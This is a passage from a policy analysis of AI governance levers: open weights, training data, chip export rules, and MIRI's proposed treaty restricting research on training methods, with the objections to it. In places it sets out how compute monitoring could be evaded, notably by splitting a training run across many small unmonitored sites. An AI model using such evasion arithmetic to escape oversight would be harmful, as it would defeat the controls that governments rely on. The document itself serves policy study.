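That is one twenty-thousandth of the compute for the original run. The company can use ordinary open tools to train a small set of additional parameters while leaving the original ones fixed, so the job fits on a server with eight H100s. Even at 20% utilisation, it would take about 13 hours and cost around $200 at $2 per chip-hour.

Neither a restriction on large-scale frameworks nor the November chip rule would much affect a company with eight chips. The company depends entirely on Upstage's decision to publish the weights.

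Training code becomes important again when the adaptation is large. For example, the Shenzhen group that trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro further spent a month getting the training run stable. Teams that use reinforcement learning may also need many chips, along with software that coordinates the model's practice attempts with its training. These developers skip the first and longest stage of training, which mainly saves compute, but they still face much of the same engineering.

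Open weights get a medium score for concentration of supply because only a few organisations can afford to train and give away a model near the frontier, but they are in several countries. In the summer of 2026, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the White House considered banning American businesses from using Chinese models, according to Dagher. Such a ban could change which models American companies use, but it would not affect people elsewhere, and the US government has no say over what Moonshot publishes next.

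### Data

Control over training data depends on whether the data is public, much as it does for software. A public dataset cannot be recalled, but a supplier can refuse to provide data that a laboratory orders.

Most of the text in a large training run comes from the public web. At about four bytes per token, the 20 trillion tokens that Upstage planned to use would take up 80 terabytes, which fits on four large hard drives. Outsiders cannot detect such a collection, and its owner can copy it as often as they like.

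Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books that formed part of the Pile, shows how little a takedown achieves. In 2023, a Danish anti-piracy group persuaded its main host to remove it on copyright grounds. By then, developers had been downloading it for almost three years, and copies continued to circulate. The takedown had some effect on organisations that a court can reach, since a large company may now avoid Books3 for fear of a lawsuit. But it could not remove the books from copies people had already downloaded or from models already trained on them.

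Website owners have more power over text they have not yet released. Reddit, whose users' links supplied the data for GPT-2 and its copies, began charging for bulk access in 2023 and later sold a licence to Google. A developer that Reddit refuses can still use the old collections, but these gradually go out of date.

Commissioned data is a more promising point of control. Laboratories can no longer collect all the training data they need from the web, and they pay experts to write and grade examples or to build simulated tasks in which a model can practise. Dagher describes American companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, that work directly with laboratories to produce this specialised material. According to Dagher, US firms also sell such data to Chinese laboratories, whose models have benefited, while policymakers have focused on chips and ignored the data companies. Dagher argues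 that officials could stop these sales under existing law.

The proposal has practical advantages that a restriction on frameworks lacks. A data company knows its customers, signs contracts with them and delivers in instalments, so it can stop supplying a customer midway. The exclusion for published material would not apply, because the company sells its material privately. A simulated office or coding task is a computer program, so export law would probably treat it as software. If BIS wanted to act quickly, it could write to a handful of suppliers, as it did with chip-design software.

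A ban would be harder to keep effective. Data companies hire people in many countries, and a Chinese firm could recruit doctors and programmers to do similar work. Customers would also keep the data they had already received. A laboratory can also generate training examples with another developer's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A government that wanted to restrict commissioned data would therefore have to restrict hosted access to models as well.

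Officials would also struggle to choose a threshold. They could count contracts, hours of expert work or the price paid, but a thousand excellent examples may be more useful than a million mediocre ones. Data has no equivalent of total processing performance, which is why it scores medium for quantifiability.

The effect of a refusal is also uncertain. A laboratory without American suppliers could still train on public text and then on its own material, though its model might be worse at the specialised work customers pay most for. Dagher argues that the data has strengthened Chinese models, which is a reason to expect some loss, but no public experiment has measured how much worse a leading model would be without it.

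### How many developers each lever could remove

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by June 2025. They came from roughly a dozen developers, most of them American, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Others were Mistral in France and Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Zhipu. Many developers do not disclose their compute, so Epoch had to estimate it, and a company near the threshold could be above or below it.

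The group has almost certainly grown since. Moonshot and Alibaba are likely additions, since both have released models with more than two trillion parameters. A 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning put the number of models trained with more than 10^25 operations at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, and the number above 10^26 at 45 to 148. The number of capable developers will be smaller, since one developer may account for many of those models. Still, any control that depends on keeping the group small has to counter its growth.

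Restricting published frameworks would probably not remove any of the dozen, because each already has its own framework or a copy of an open one, and enough engineers to maintain it.

Chip controls could exclude more of the dozen, but today's US rules target only China and a few other countries, so they could at most exclude the handful of Chinese companies. They have not yet done so: ByteDance and its domestic competitors still train large models on chips they bought earlier, rented abroad, obtained illegally or ordered from Huawei. The November rule closes much of the rental route, but its effect should become visible only after the licence deadline in February 2027.

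In principle, chip controls could reach much further. Nearly all of the dozen developers depend on advanced chips from TSMC, so the governments that control its supply chain could together limit any of them. The United States would need a law on domestic training to limit OpenAI or Google, since export rules do not govern how American companies use chips at home. Raising the scale to 10^26 operations would also make chip controls more effective against China, because Chinese-made chips can meet much less of the need.

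A control on closed weights would not reduce the count, since everyone on the list trains their own models. It is meant to stop a thief or a customer from obtaining a model they could not train themselves. One theft could let an organisation with a few servers use a model that took 10^26 operations to train, but it would not make that organisation a capable developer at any scale. An order restricting hosted access, like the one in June, likewise removes users without changing the number of developers. A ban on selling commissioned data to China would probably leave the count unchanged too, but might widen the gap between the Chinese developers and the rest.

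Upstage, Arcee and the Swiss team behind Apertus have all trained models with roughly 10^24 operations or a little more, and there is no good count of the other developers at this scale. For these developers, writing a framework would cost a lot compared with a training run. If open frameworks had never existed, some of them would probably not have started, and a restriction might have removed more developers at this scale than at any other. Now that the frameworks have been widely copied, a restriction would exclude only a newcomer that needed support for new chips and could neither write it nor get it from anyone else. The November chip rule would also exclude few of these developers, since a run of this size fits under its threshold.

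Small groups that adapt open models outnumber all of these developers. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million by late 2025, many of them adaptations of someone else's work. Frameworks and large clusters matter little to the people who make these adaptations. If the leading developers stopped publishing weights, these groups would have only the models already in circulation, which would gradually fall behind newer ones. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have to stop publishing weights, as would American companies.

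## Proposals to restrict research on training methods, and the objections

The November 2026 chip rule lets a Chinese company rent up to about 760 H100s from a data centre without a licence. A training run of 10^25 operations would take more than a year on those chips. If better methods let the company reach the same capability with a 27th of the operations, the run would take two weeks. Limits on chips therefore weaken as methods improve, and some people who want to slow AI development propose restricting research on the methods too. They are mainly concerned with algorithmic insight, not the code in existing training frameworks.

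The fullest case for restricting this research comes from staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Owners of a dangerous model also have no reliable way to prove to a rival that they have deleted every copy. Barnett therefore favours a ceiling on training compute, to stop anyone from training such models in the first place. The ceiling works only while models trained below it are harmless, and better training methods keep making those models more capable. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to hold AI back for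 more than a few months.

### How better methods erode a compute threshold

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the factor is g, a capability that takes C operations today will take C / g^t operations after t years.

The table applies this to a ceiling of 10^24 operations, which MIRI staff have proposed for a treaty. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and the third column shows how long that many would need at 40% utilisation. The last column shows when the capability would become reachable with 10^22 operations, below which the treaty would not monitor training.

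| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Falls to 10^22 operations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 5 years | Never |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 68 days | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10^21 | 44 hours | 2 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^18 | 12 minutes | 1.1 years |

To keep the same capabilities out of reach for three years, regulators would have to lower the ceiling by a factor of 27 at the slow end of the range and 216,000 at the fast end. Even at the slow rate, 16 unmonitored chips would become enough to train a model that now needs a large cluster.

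The slow rate comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The fast rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the lines gave a rate of 60 times a year, but the median was 16. The author expected a rate of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A rate of 60 is therefore a poor basis for a three-year forecast.

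Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that training methods become about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It calls the evidence shoddy, because few developers disclose their compute and models can do better on tests than in real use. It also points out that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two models' designs are not that different. In a simpler comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a lower rate of two to five times a year.

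Better data may explain much of the gain in training efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each combination of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 training operations, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest data did, while the newest design made it only 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest design did. A ban that covered model design but not text filtering would have missed most of that progress. The result may not hold for large models, which can tolerate worse data, and the experiment left out synthetic data.

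Some of the fastest gains come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. A treaty that stopped larger training runs would also stop the supply of better models to imitate, so progress under the treaty might be slower than the recent record suggests.

#### Whether small developers get the same benefit

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach a conclusion similar to Barnett's by a different route. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. In their model, the error in predicting text is

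L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is compute, adjusted for better methods, and 1.7 is an error that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in C removes only about 30% of the error that remains above 1.7. The richer developer runs into these diminishing returns sooner, so its lead peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks.

The paper suggests that limits on compute may not keep advanced capabilities from spreading. If so, governments would need far more monitoring or new targets for regulation, which could include data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. The paper does not propose rules for these targets. Its model relies on error in predicting text, which may be a poor guide to what an AI system can do, and its comparison of real models of similar size was inconclusive.

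Gundlach's next paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), casts doubt on the assumption that better methods help both developers equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known innovations. Most of these innovations improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, was much larger and grew with scale, from about 6 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

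The team extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023 and estimated that methods had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be just 20-fold. If new methods mostly help large runs, someone with 16 chips would catch up much more slowly than the table implies. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the estimates for large runs depend on a long extrapolation. The estimates also leave out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred.

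### Whether limits on compute would slow the research

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a cap on compute might slow their work without a ban on research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked for evidence in 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some carried over from earlier models. All concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They include model designs, optimizers, and ways to process data and divide work among chips.

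For each innovation, Barnett estimated the operations used for every model in the original paper's experiments and added them up. Barnett also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips, because testing some ideas takes many chips but only for a short time.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Combined chip speed, in trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
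| Transformer | Provides the basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Calculates attention faster | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model and its optimizer records among chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or a cap of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Researchers developed the transformer, probably the most valuable of them, on one machine with less than a tenth of an H100's peak speed. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would dramatically slow progress and that US chip controls are unlikely to slow research on methods in rival countries.

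The estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at closed laboratories, so progress took more compute than estimated. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use their chips more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations by 2028, and a cap at that level might begin to hold research back.

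Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues are more optimistic about what compute limits could achieve. If a method's advantage appears only in large runs, researchers without large clusters may never notice it. The transformer is consistent with both views, since it took little compute to invent but gained most of its value at scale. A compute cap might therefore delay researchers in recognizing good ideas more than in inventing them.

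Chip limits would restrict research on software for large-scale training the most. Testing ZeRO, which Microsoft built into DeepSpeed, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s, six times the smaller cap. A government that already limited large clusters would have less need for a separate ban on this kind of research.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, is the most detailed proposal. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. The ceiling is low by current standards, and would have banned the training run of 1.4 × 10^24 operations that Upstage planned for Solar Open.

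Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The authors define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The article covers:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the compute it needs;
- methods of training across scattered sites that would let developers avoid monitored facilities;
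- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. Countries could not fund, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. A lecturer could break the rules by explaining a prohibited method, even without sharing any code. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs between the two thresholds used only approved methods.

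Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see three dangers in letting it continue. Steady progress would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary home computers, and monitoring those computers would be intrusive and perhaps impossible. A breakthrough could have the same effect without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of normal progress. Researchers might also find an approach quite different from today's that needs far less compute.

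The closest precedent Scher and colleagues cite is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues say that such precedents show a rule is feasible but do not establish that it would work for AI. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the proposed treaty.

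### Objections and replies

#### Ideas leak

An insight is even easier to copy than code, and engineers take it with them when they change jobs. *Model Panic*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that a government can restrict a particular model but not the capability behind it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Within weeks, two security firms achieved comparable results by combining older open-weight models.

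Defenders of a research ban can answer that discoveries cannot leak if they are never made. A ban on publication alone would not prevent leaks, because laboratories would keep making discoveries that their staff could take elsewhere. A ban on research would still have to prevent independent rediscovery, which the compute-caps study shows may take little hardware.

#### Academic and safety research would suffer

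Universities depend on being able to publish and teach. Safety researchers also often work on training methods, and the same method can improve both safety and capability. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. This method later helped developers make chatbots both better behaved and far more useful. Under the draft treaty, officials would have had to decide in advance which of those effects mattered more.

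Scher and colleagues reply that a ban can be narrow, and that their category of monitored research allows work that officials do not want to stop. That would help only if researchers could tell which category their work was in. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how governments could enforce the draft's research rules, deliberately does not define the boundary. Until officials defined it, cautious universities might avoid much more research than the treaty required.

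Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests a compromise for finished models, in which developers would assess each model's risks and give the most dangerous ones only to vetted researchers. A similar arrangement for training methods would allow some safety research to continue, but reviewers would have to judge a method before anyone knew how well it worked at scale.

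#### Restrictions favour incumbents

If a government banned only publication, the leading laboratories would keep their private methods while universities and newcomers lost access to new ones. Small developers might lose less than this suggests if, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found, the biggest improvements mostly help large training runs. But they would still lose the chance to learn from the leaders and eventually compete with them.

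The treaty would treat incumbents more harshly, since it would stop both their largest training runs and their research. It would also give governments new powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse those powers, but consider it more dangerous to let a few company leaders control superintelligence.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models would deepen poorer countries' dependence and push users towards unsupervised channels. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer AI chips, so for many others open-weight models are the main route to advanced AI. This objection is stronger against restrictions on weights than against restrictions on training research, because a country without large clusters can use a downloaded model at once but can do little with a new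 method for training on 10,000 chips.

#### Users would turn to foreign tools

R Street argues that American restrictions send customers to Chinese developers. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, a cheap and capable open-weight model, the day after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Zhipu's founder publicly criticised sudden restrictions on leading models. The timing of the release helped the company, but R Street does not measure how many customers switched.

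The same problem would limit a ban on training research in one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a global agreement with sanctions and, in extreme cases, action to disrupt projects that break the rules. Such an agreement would answer the objection in principle, but their argument gives little support to a ban by the United States alone.

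#### Governments could not verify a ban

Research is harder to monitor than chips because inspectors cannot see what someone is thinking about. The draft treaty therefore relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, whistleblower protections and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people do this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A secret programme would have trouble recruiting many of them without another government noticing.

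Small projects would be harder to detect. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the draft acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach unnoticed. *The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that governments may not let rivals inspect their classified programmes.

AI agents make restrictions on research harder to enforce, because a government cannot interview them or track their careers. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they saw no clear sign that existing models could greatly speed up AI research. By 2026, agents had improved attention kernels and written small training frameworks. To keep agents from doing restricted research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use finished models as well as what they train, and running a model takes far fewer chips than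 training one.

### Why the case does not extend to existing frameworks

A compute threshold counts operations. A more efficient framework completes them sooner but does not reduce the number that a capability requires, so the threshold stays as strict. A faster framework can still help someone train in secret with fewer hidden chips. But a developer at 40% utilisation can gain at most 2.5-fold from a faster framework, while better training methods would yield a 27-fold gain in three years, even at the slow end of Barnett's range.

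All the dangers that Scher and colleagues describe concern future discoveries, so someone could accept their whole argument and still see no benefit in restricting frameworks that have been public for years.

Software for training across scattered sites is the main exception. Ordinary frameworks need fast connections between servers, which keeps a large run in one place where inspectors can find it. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for many steps between exchanges of results. Sixty sites with 16 H100s each would all be small enough to escape the treaty's monitoring, but together they could complete 10^24 operations in about 30 days at 40% utilisation. Slow connections would probably lower that utilisation.

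Barnett reports that leading companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on such methods, and one group has trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. They could also restrict further research, as the draft treaty would. But the American company Prime Intellect published code for one of these methods in 2024, so a ban could delay only later improvements.

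New versions of ordinary frameworks can include new research findings, as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM did in 2021. A ban on publishing such research would keep those findings out of updates, but it need not stop NVIDIA from fixing bugs or adding support for new chips.
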